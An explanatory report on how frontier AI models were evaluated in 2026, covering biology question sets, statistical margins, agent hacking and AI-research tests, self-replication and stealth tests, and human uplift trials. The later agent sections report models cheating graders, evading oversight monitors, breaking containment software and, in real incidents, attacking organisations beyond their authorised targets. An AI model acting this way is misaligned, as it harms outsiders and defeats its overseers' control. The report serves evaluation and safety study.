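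The scoring of refusals makes a large difference. On the tacit knowledge set, GPT-6 Astra's score rises by the equivalent of 16 questions out of 60 when OpenAI counts refusals as correct, and only this adjusted score passes the expert mark. OpenAI calls it a conservative upper bound, since the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI concluded that the model had passed three of its four tests and should be treated as High as a precaution. Without the adjustment, it would have passed two.

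SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out. By that method, OpenAI's own virology figures for GPT-6 Astra would give a score of about 60%, between the two it published. SecureBio measured 57.8% on a pre-release version. The method is reasonable when a model refuses few questions but unreliable when it refuses many. In an earlier SecureBio assessment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in its sets on human disease and molecular biology. They scored higher than the model under test on the questions they answered, but those may have been the easier ones.

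A good score in one area of biology is also weak evidence of ability in others. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology and slightly higher on human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on highly specialised knowledge.

### How precise a score is

TroubleshootingBench shows how much uncertainty a single percentage can hide. It has 52 procedures with three questions each, which makes 156 questions, and the expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Suppose the questions are a random sample of all the questions one could ask of this kind, and that each is independent of the others. The 95% margin of error is then

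1.96 × √(0.364 × 0.636 / 156) ≈ 0.075,

or about 7.5 percentage points either way. An expert who scored 36.4% on these questions might score anywhere from 29% to 44% on the full range of possible ones.

The true margin is wider because the questions are not independent. Someone who knows a procedure well is likely to do well on all three questions about it. If people always got either all three right or all three wrong, the set would be equivalent to only 52 independent questions, and the margin would be about 13 points. The true margin is therefore between 7.5 and 13 points.

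The choice of experts also adds uncertainty. With 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so replacing one or two of them could have changed it noticeably. Even if OpenAI drew its experts at random from the relevant profession, there is a 7% chance (0.8 to the power of 12) that all 12 fell below the profession's 80th percentile.

GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score is 12 points above the expert mark. That lead barely exceeds its margin of error, which is about 11 points if we treat the two scores as independent and ignore the shared procedures. The shared procedures widen the margin, but using the same questions for the model and the experts probably narrows it. The adjusted lead of 27 points is much harder to attribute to chance, though it depends on giving the model credit for every question it refused. A developer that compares a score with a threshold should therefore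 also report the margin of error, especially when the result is close.

### The UK AI Security Institute's comparison with PhD-level experts

Government testing supports the broad finding that models outscore many experts on biology and chemistry questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The Institute wrote a private question set for each subject, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. It generally ran each task ten times per model. The expert baselines were 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

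In 2022, models scored about 40% below the biology baseline. They first passed it at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best exceeded it by about 60%. These percentages are relative to a baseline score of 38%, so the best models scored about 61% and got well over a third of the questions wrong. The Institute described chemistry as quickly catching up. It also found models up to 90% better than human experts, in relative terms, at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

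Most of the experts in the baseline held PhDs in relevant subjects, but the Institute also accepted equivalent professionals. Its example is someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy, who may know less about laboratory technique than a working scientist, so the baseline deserves some caution. Still, the result is unlikely to be due to leaked answers or luck, because the questions were private, the runs were repeated and the lead was large. The models compared are also more than a year old.

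### Knowledge and hands-on skill

A question set can show that a model has knowledge a novice lacks, and it lets developers compare one model with the next under the same conditions. Like other proxy tests, it leaves out hands-on work. A troubleshooting question also includes the relevant facts and a description of the failure, whereas someone in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and decide which observations matter.

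OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a new set, BioBasicsBench, of 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. The new tasks are closer to laboratory work, but a model can still pass without anyone handling a sample.

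### Saturation and leaked questions

OpenAI suspects that its tacit knowledge set may be saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between models, and that TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation. It is considering retiring both. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) shows that the company was still using TroubleshootingBench for its specialised life-science model at the end of October.

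A question set can stop being useful well before models score 100%, if the remaining questions are ambiguous or have disputed answers. Saturation is therefore a concern even on TroubleshootingBench, where the highest model score is 63%. Progress on virology questions may be slowing for this reason. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, but the later Mythos 5.1 reached only 58%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models have stopped improving at virology or the remaining questions are flawed.

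Once a model has passed the expert mark on a question set, a higher score adds little to the case for treating it as High. The same questions are of little use for deciding whether a model is Critical, because that level concerns new threats and the questions have answers that experts already know.

Leaked questions cause the opposite problem by making a model look more capable than it is. A model that saw a public set in training may remember the answers. OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions as short-answer ones, but this only partly solves the problem, because a model could still remember the correct fix. Leakage seems not to have helped GPT-6 Astra much on ProtocolQA, since it stayed below the expert mark.

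Models can also exploit clues in the wording or the pattern of answers. SecureBio made a second version of its virology test that is more resistant to such shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. The similar scores are good evidence that shortcuts explain little of its performance, though the model may still have seen some of the material before.

A test can give away information about its answers even when its questions are private. In one OpenAI test on unpublished data, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some interim versions of a model inferred from the name of a software variable that exactly one was correct. OpenAI cited this among its reasons for retiring the test.

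### Newer tests without known answers

OpenAI now judges whether a model is Critical in biology mostly by asking it to predict laboratory results that scientists have not published. A model cannot have memorised such results, and success should require more than recalling facts. GPT-6 Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional threshold on all four current tests. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a harmless virus shell will assemble. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, while a simple method using a freely available protein model scored 0.288.

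These thresholds have a weaker basis than the expert scores on the older sets, because an expert's opinion of what a score would mean is a less direct comparison than an expert's own score on the same task. For three of the four tests, OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey that asked 14 outside experts what score would be concerning. It says that setting the thresholds was difficult.

The GPT-6.2 card adds three tests that OpenAI describes as exploratory, according to the passages Turner quotes:

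- **Bio-Probe** asks a model to estimate the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. With so few, even a simple right-or-wrong score near 50% would have a margin of about 21 points.
- **EUREKA-Bench** is OpenAI's proxy for scientific creativity in computational biology. The company grades the accuracy of each method separately from its novelty, so a model cannot earn full marks by applying a standard technique well.
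- **A simulated laboratory exercise** from Sequitur Research gives a model several weeks' worth of work on harmless organisms. The model has to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance.

The laboratory exercise comes closest to the practical work that question sets leave out, but it assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, which a novice would not have. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on the exercise would be concerning.

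## Tasks carried out by AI agents: hacking, AI research and acting without supervision

Evaluators test what a model can do, rather than just what it knows, by running it as an agent that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. Agent tests supply most of the evidence on cyberattacks and automated AI research, and scores on them rose steeply during 2026. The tests have also become risky to run. At least twice that year, agents taking a hacking test acted against real organisations.

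### How an agent test works

Evaluators give the agent a goal and a set of tools inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. The agent repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it finishes or uses up its budget. Evaluators may set the budget in hours, money or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). A program then checks whether the agent succeeded. In a hacking test, evaluators often hide a secret string of characters, called a flag, that the agent should only be able to get by breaking in.

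In PostTrainBench Lite, one of the tests OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra, the agent gets a small, untuned language model, one graphics processor, internet access and five hours to raise the small model's score on a benchmark. The agent scores 0 if the small model doesn't improve and 1 if it matches a version already tuned to follow instructions. Another model reviews the run for cheating, such as training on the test answers, and the agent scores 0 if it finds any.

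Every part of this design can change the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable agents appear, how hard a task they can solve and how fast the field seems to be moving. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the hardware set-up alone can shift coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate leading models.

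The automatic check can also be wrong. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can find flaws in browser software, did not reliably detect whether an agent had found the intended flaw, so it had a second agent audit the work instead. Agents may also pass a check without doing the task, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scores may therefore be too high because an agent found a shortcut, or too low because the evaluators stopped it too early.

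### Scores over several attempts

The same agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time, because models choose their words partly at random. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and have to decide how to count the results. Pass@1 is the success rate of single attempts. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then

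pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts would score about 72% (1 − 0.9^12) at pass@12. That is about seven times its success rate on a single attempt, so scores with different values of k cannot be compared.

Readers can't use the formula to convert one score into the other either, because some tasks are easy for a given agent and others are beyond it. If an agent always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, its pass@1 and pass@12 are both 10%. Real results fall between this case and the formula's prediction. In OpenAI's original 2024 study of MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the best agent earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions at pass@1 and 34.1% at pass@8. If every competition had been equally hard for the agent, its pass@8 would have been 77%.

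Even within one test, the result depends on how success is counted. Irregular, a security company, ran GPT-6 Astra on ten long hacking scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59%, but the model solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The average is more relevant when an attacker's first failure would set off an alarm. If the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, the number of scenarios solved at least once is more relevant.

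### Cyber: from puzzles to unknown flaws

The first cyber tests used puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions, in which people race to break into deliberately weakened programs. Cybench, a public set from 2024, has 40 of these puzzles, and the best model in the original study solved 17.5% of them without hints. In 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest competitions, ahead of 93% of human entrants. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using its own set of puzzles and CVE-Bench, a benchmark on known flaws, because models scored too high for either to be informative.

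The next harder tests use known flaws in real software. In CyberGym, the public benchmark on which Z.ai published a score, an agent gets a description of an old flaw in an open-source program and has to produce an input that triggers it. ExploitBench is harder. It uses 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web page code, and an agent earns partial credit as it gets closer to taking control. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

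OpenAI warned that the score may be inflated, because a model's training data may include descriptions of old flaws. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from the public record. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and treats the 61-point gap as a measure of how much the old benchmark overstated the model's ability.

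That comparison is probably too harsh. ExploitBench combines the best results from five attempts at each flaw. If the 39% is a success rate for single attempts, the best-of-five rate for the same runs could be anywhere between 39% and 92%. Recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. And during the newer test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws, which memory cannot explain.

ExploitGym has 869 challenges and stricter rules. The agent works offline, gets no credit for partial progress, and passes only if a second agent confirms that it used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze.

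The most demanding tests involve previously unknown flaws, so there is no answer to leak. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 targets inspired by software the company uses to contain its own agents, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Irregular's FrontierCyber covers real software and hardware. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests for which both have results.

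| Test | Task | How success is counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | At least once in 4 attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through 22 pieces of containment software | Targets solved | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real products | Challenges solved, of 226 | 86 | 34 |
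| CyScenarioBench | Complete ten long attack scenarios | Average success rate | 59% | 27% |
| Zero Energy | Break into a well-protected simulated company | Completed runs | 11 of 11 | None |

SRE-Bench was new in the September card and is already close to its ceiling. If attempts are independent, as is usually assumed, a pass@4 of 99.2% implies a pass@1 of at least 70%, and Sol's score implies at least 25%. By OpenAI's count, the 262 programs are versions of only 19 originals, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

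In Irregular's tests on FrontierCyber, Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Sol solved between 14% and 17% in each of these categories. Human ratings of difficulty evidently do not match what is difficult for models, so it would be unwise to argue that a model is safe because it failed a task that experts consider easier. However, neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, elite, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which has all the extra protections its makers recommend.

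### Simulated company networks

Besides finding a flaw, an intruder has to move from machine to machine, gain wider access and reach something valuable. Evaluators test these steps in a cyber range, a simulated network where an agent starts with limited access and has to work its way to a goal.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The later version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

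Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. The success at Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no model had completed it before.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones, in two or three of ten attempts depending on the account. The news site gentic.news took the similarity between the two companies' models as a hint that current architectures had reached a ceiling, but AISI's next major result made that hard to believe.

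Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has built so far, represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for the model to find. It also follows many of the practices that defenders recommend.

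GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is an implausible explanation, even with so few runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, its chance of 12 straight successes would have been less than 5%.

The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

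AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models can compromise a more secure network without human help. There are limits to what follows from that:

- **Safeguards.** AISI switched off the protections that would normally stop the models from carrying out attacks, so the result concerns ability and not what the public can get the models to do.
- **Size and isolation.** The network was smaller than that of a typical company and had no internet connection, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) notes.
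- **Defenders.** No security team was on duty. An agent that spends 15 hours exploring a real company's network would give such a team time to notice it.
- **A configuration error.** Early on, a mistake gave the models access to internal resources beyond the boundary AISI had intended, although neither model obtained login credentials.

The most important of these limits is the lack of defenders. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges have none and that agents are not penalised for triggering alerts. Zero Energy therefore shows that a model can find and follow a route into a well-configured network, but not how often it would reach the end undetected. A model that fails without triggering alerts would get the same score as one that fails after triggering them, although only the first could safely try again.

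### The grounds for OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's rating came before the Zero Energy results. To reach the Critical level, a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions described earlier, on exploiting unknown flaws and on carrying out complete attacks. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that its next model would reach this level. By the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, it believed the model met the threshold.

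The strongest evidence for the first condition came from tests supervised by OpenAI's experts. They tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. This restriction matters because in most AI-assisted work of this kind, a specialist suggests where the model should look and redirects it when an approach fails.

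Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and, after 29 hours, used them to break out of the browser's protections. The experts then realised that the tested version lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded 12 hours later. On the operating system, it went from a limited account to full control within 12 hours.

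Two targets are a small sample for a condition that refers to *many* systems, and Irregular's finding of no success against fully hardened targets seems to be evidence that the condition is not met. Both results could be right, because OpenAI may have put much more effort into each target than Irregular did. OpenAI can also cite discoveries from its other tests. But in September the public case for Critical depended heavily on work that OpenAI had done itself and could describe only in outline, because the affected products might still be vulnerable.

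Zero Energy filled much of that gap. It is directly relevant to the second condition, and AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. Outsiders now have better evidence for this rating than for most others in the field, though that evidence came three months after OpenAI released the first of the two models.

OpenAI's safeguards protect only against misuse of its own models. In July AISI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. The best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that the trend cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models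 will reproduce the larger jumps that closed models made in 2026.

### AI research

Tests of AI research measure whether an agent can do the work of the people who build models. METR's RE-Bench, an early standard published in 2024, has seven open-ended problems, such as making a piece of training code run faster. More than 60 human experts attempted them under the same conditions as the agents. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With more time, the agents stalled while the experts kept improving. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours.

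That pattern gave developers a reason to think that agents could not yet sustain a research project, but it has since weakened. Anthropic's recent models beat the best human results on many of the company's own research tasks. *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better on FrontierML, a newer benchmark from Induction Labs, when they had more computing power and data. If agents now make good use of larger budgets, a short test will underestimate their abilities.

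MLE-Bench tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and compares their entries with the human leaderboard. OpenAI has since revised the test to use 72 problems, some from 2025 and 2026, and to rank each solution against strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computing power. The change keeps the test useful for comparing models with each other, but scores no longer show how a model compares with people.

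OpenAI relies on four other tests, including PostTrainBench Lite and one in which the agent has to speed up low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. In another, called NanoGPT, the agent has to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as it can, and its score is the share of the original training time that it saves. The best human solution scores 72%, so it takes a little over a quarter of the original time. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI noted that success on one graphics processor does not demonstrate the ability to run training at the frontier.

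The most realistic of the four evaluations uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which OpenAI considered below the score that would indicate High capability. With 41 bugs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so a model close to the threshold could score above or below it by chance.

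OpenAI replaced its older tests partly because their results had become misleading. One test was close to saturation. Another used problems that had delayed the company's own research, and a review found that some were impossible for agents to solve under the test conditions. Impossible problems lower every model's score and can make a capable agent seem too weak to be dangerous.

### Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's conclusions

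OpenAI's published results in September put GPT-6 Astra below the High threshold on research debugging, but in November the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. OpenAI separates the tests it used for this rating from those it ran only for information. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 falls below Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

OpenAI and Anthropic set different standards. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI defined High as the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace of progress or is close to replacing its research staff. Giving every researcher a good assistant would not necessarily double the pace. If AI did half of a company's research work twice as fast and left the other half unchanged, the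 pace would rise by a third. Even if AI did that half instantly, the pace would only double. A model could therefore be correctly rated High by OpenAI and below the threshold by Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on different evidence. OpenAI sets tasks and publishes scores, so outsiders can see what the model did and argue about whether the tasks are representative. The weakness of this method is that it uses 41 bugs to judge whether a model can do the work of a research laboratory, which also involves choosing what to study and knowing when to give up. Anthropic avoids that inference by looking at staff experience and internal measures of the company's progress, as it did for Claude Mythos 5.1.

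Measuring the pace of progress directly is better in principle, but it has serious practical problems. Progress also depends on hiring, luck and how much computing power the company has bought, so AI's contribution is difficult to isolate. A doubling can only be recognised as sustained some time after it begins, when a warning is less useful. Anthropic also keeps many of the measures private, so outsiders cannot check its calculations.

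OpenAI's positive finding is easier to accept than Anthropic's negative one. A company has little to gain by overstating a danger that obliges it to add safeguards, whereas Anthropic's finding of "below threshold" is convenient for the company and hard to check because the evidence is unpublished. These doubts justify asking Anthropic for more data, but they don't show that Opus 5.5 has crossed the threshold.

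### Self-replication, stealth and situational awareness

A third set of tests covers what an agent could do if nobody controlled it. Some measure the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running. AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, splits the problem into four parts: getting money and computing power, copying out the model's files, setting them up on another machine, and keeping the copy running there. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the groups, and on nine when AISI counted only the hardest version of each.

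Pass@10 is a generous measure here. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a pass@10 score above 50%. Real replication would also require success at every stage in one sequence. AISI therefore concluded that the models of the time were not a credible threat, though they were improving quickly. Its later trends report shows success rates on replication tests rising from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

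Google DeepMind published tests of stealth and situational awareness in 2025. Five stealth tasks measure whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it, and 11 situational awareness tasks measure what it can work out about itself and its surroundings, such as whether it is being tested. None of the models tested reached a level that concerned the researchers. A model that fails both kinds of task is unlikely to be able to sabotage its developer unnoticed, whatever its aims, so low scores allow a developer to put off harder questions about those aims.

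That argument is getting harder to make. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. On stealth, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks such monitors will soon be of little use where they matter most, although those that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts.

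OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to hide, so their results measure its ability to do so and are not evidence that it hides without being told to. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. This suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks simple enough to need little written reasoning.

Developers now publish less on self-replication than on stealth. Google DeepMind still reports stealth and situational awareness under a formal level, and OpenAI publishes results on evading monitors but does not rate them. Self-replication is not among OpenAI's three rated categories, and Anthropic's list of areas for Claude Opus 4.8 has no separate entry for it. Meta considers autonomy as part of loss of control.

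The decline in replication tests is understandable, because a model that can break into a well-protected network has already shown one of the hardest skills needed for replication. But the cyber tests don't cover the other skills, such as paying for computers or staying hidden for weeks, and these are becoming easier.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

The 2026 incidents provided unplanned evidence. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond the target they are authorised to attack when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

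A score of zero is encouraging, but the test covers a narrow range of situations. The company designed it with the incident in mind and has acknowledged that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, particularly since the model may recognise a test. Simulations that AISI published soon afterwards, on 28 September, gave a concrete reason for doubt. In them, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach people indirectly, by tampering with software they rely on.

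AISI also had an incident, during what it called a routine cyber evaluation, in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack that no one had asked for. AISI paused testing, and on 1 October it described the changes it had made to secure its evaluations and said there was more to do. By 10 November it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

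Within a few months, models from two developers had acted against outsiders while being tested by two different organisations, one of them a government body that specialises in this work. A hacking test rewards an agent for finding ways past barriers, and the sandbox is one more barrier. Evaluators also usually switch off the safeguards to see the agent's full ability. These incidents therefore shouldn't be put down to one company's carelessness. OpenAI's results on Sandbox Bench suggest that the sandbox can quickly become a weaker barrier, since Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software of the kind used for containment, while the previous model broke through only one. OpenAI adds that it does not rely on this first layer of containment alone.

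Evaluators can respond by cutting the agent off from the internet. Zero Energy had no internet connection, Irregular ran its tests without one, and the current version of ExploitGym keeps agents offline, partly to prevent cheating and partly to make escape harder. But real attackers look things up, download tools and use outside services, so an offline test may understate what an agent could do. OpenAI gave Astra web access in its expert-led tests but had people supervise the work, some of which ran for more than a day.

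Realistic tests therefore take more effort than their running costs suggest. Twelve median runs of Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 in model usage, but specialists spent five months building it. Two models then solved it the first time AISI tried them, so it is of little use for measuring anything stronger. When tests use real software, each unknown flaw that an agent finds is a hazard until the maintainers fix it. OpenAI and Irregular both have to report such flaws and withhold the details until then, which prevents outsiders from repeating their most informative experiments.

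## Trials with human participants and expert judgement

Question sets and agent tests measure what a model can do by itself, but someone who misuses a model has to ask it the right questions, notice its mistakes and carry out its advice. Controlled uplift trials therefore test people and the model together. Developers also draw on the judgement of outside experts and their own staff, especially when a trial would take too long.

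### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor they are worried about, such as novices or recent PhDs, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders mark the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Because assignment is random, the groups should be about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

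A trial with human participants comes closer to measuring the added risk than a question set does, because it counts only help that people managed to use and could not have found online.

Trials are slow. The largest laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to an essay by one of the people behind it (published by METR, 2026). Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The author considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since the question set LAB-Bench cost even more, at $2.9 million.

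One proposal is to run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the quicker tests that developers run for each release. This works only if developers can still tighten the safeguards after release, which they can't do once they have published a model's weights.

### The largest laboratory trial

The trial began at Panoplia Laboratories, now called Active Site, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped fund it. This is the 153-person trial that CSIS cited for finding no significant effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

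The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these participants, 77 had access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that block hazardous exchanges, and the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not which methods or materials to use.

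The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead.

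The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

The group with models did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

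The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison, because the researchers added it after seeing how few people had finished. Its range still includes the possibility of no effect, but the upper end makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled novices' chances of success on a typical task of this kind.

The result surprised many specialists. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 12% of participants to succeed without models and 27% with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that if a future trial found a much larger, fivefold uplift, they would associate it with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they evidently regard laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles.

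### Trials with computer tasks and written plans

Trials without laboratory work have found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, reports a trial in which 57 novices answered biology questions or completed coding tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline.

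The commentary *Novice Uplift?* reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most of the questions wrong despite the impressive ratio. Several of the tasks were existing question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, on which a novice could do well by copying the model's answer. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them.

Anthropic ran two trials for Claude Opus 4.6 in which participants produced written work. In one, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to plan new biological workflows. Those with access to a model scored about twice as high as those without. The company had decided in advance that the result would cross its threshold only if the difference was significant and at least some participants fully succeeded. The graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to work.

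In the other trial, PhD-level biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus that is difficult to work with. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The protocols averaged 6.6 failures with Opus 4.6, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 8.4 with Opus 4. We can't conclude that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than its predecessor, because its users had three days and Opus 4.5's users had four.

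Anthropic repeated the exercise in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Twelve people using the model averaged 4.3 failures, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. None produced a complete protocol.

The company had originally treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal, but it made this threshold harder to reach by lowering it to 1.8 when it reported on Opus 4.6. That model would have missed both thresholds, whereas Mythos Preview would have met the original one.

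A developer that changes a threshold between models invites suspicion, but there is a good argument for this change. Suppose that the 18 possible failures are independent and equally likely. An average of 4.5 means that a protocol avoids each one with probability 0.75, so the chance of avoiding all of them is

0.75^18 ≈ 0.6%.

At an average of 1.8 failures, the chance of a flawless protocol is 0.9^18, or about 15%. Protocols that almost never worked could therefore have met the old mark. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, which would make flawless ones more common than this estimate. A skilled reader might also repair the best protocols, which had only two failures.

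Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the company's first open-weight model, describes a 20-person trial from November 2026. The comparison group used another model, Kimi K3, instead of the internet alone. The groups' average scores were 0.4 and 6.6, but one participant was an outlier and the difference was not statistically significant.

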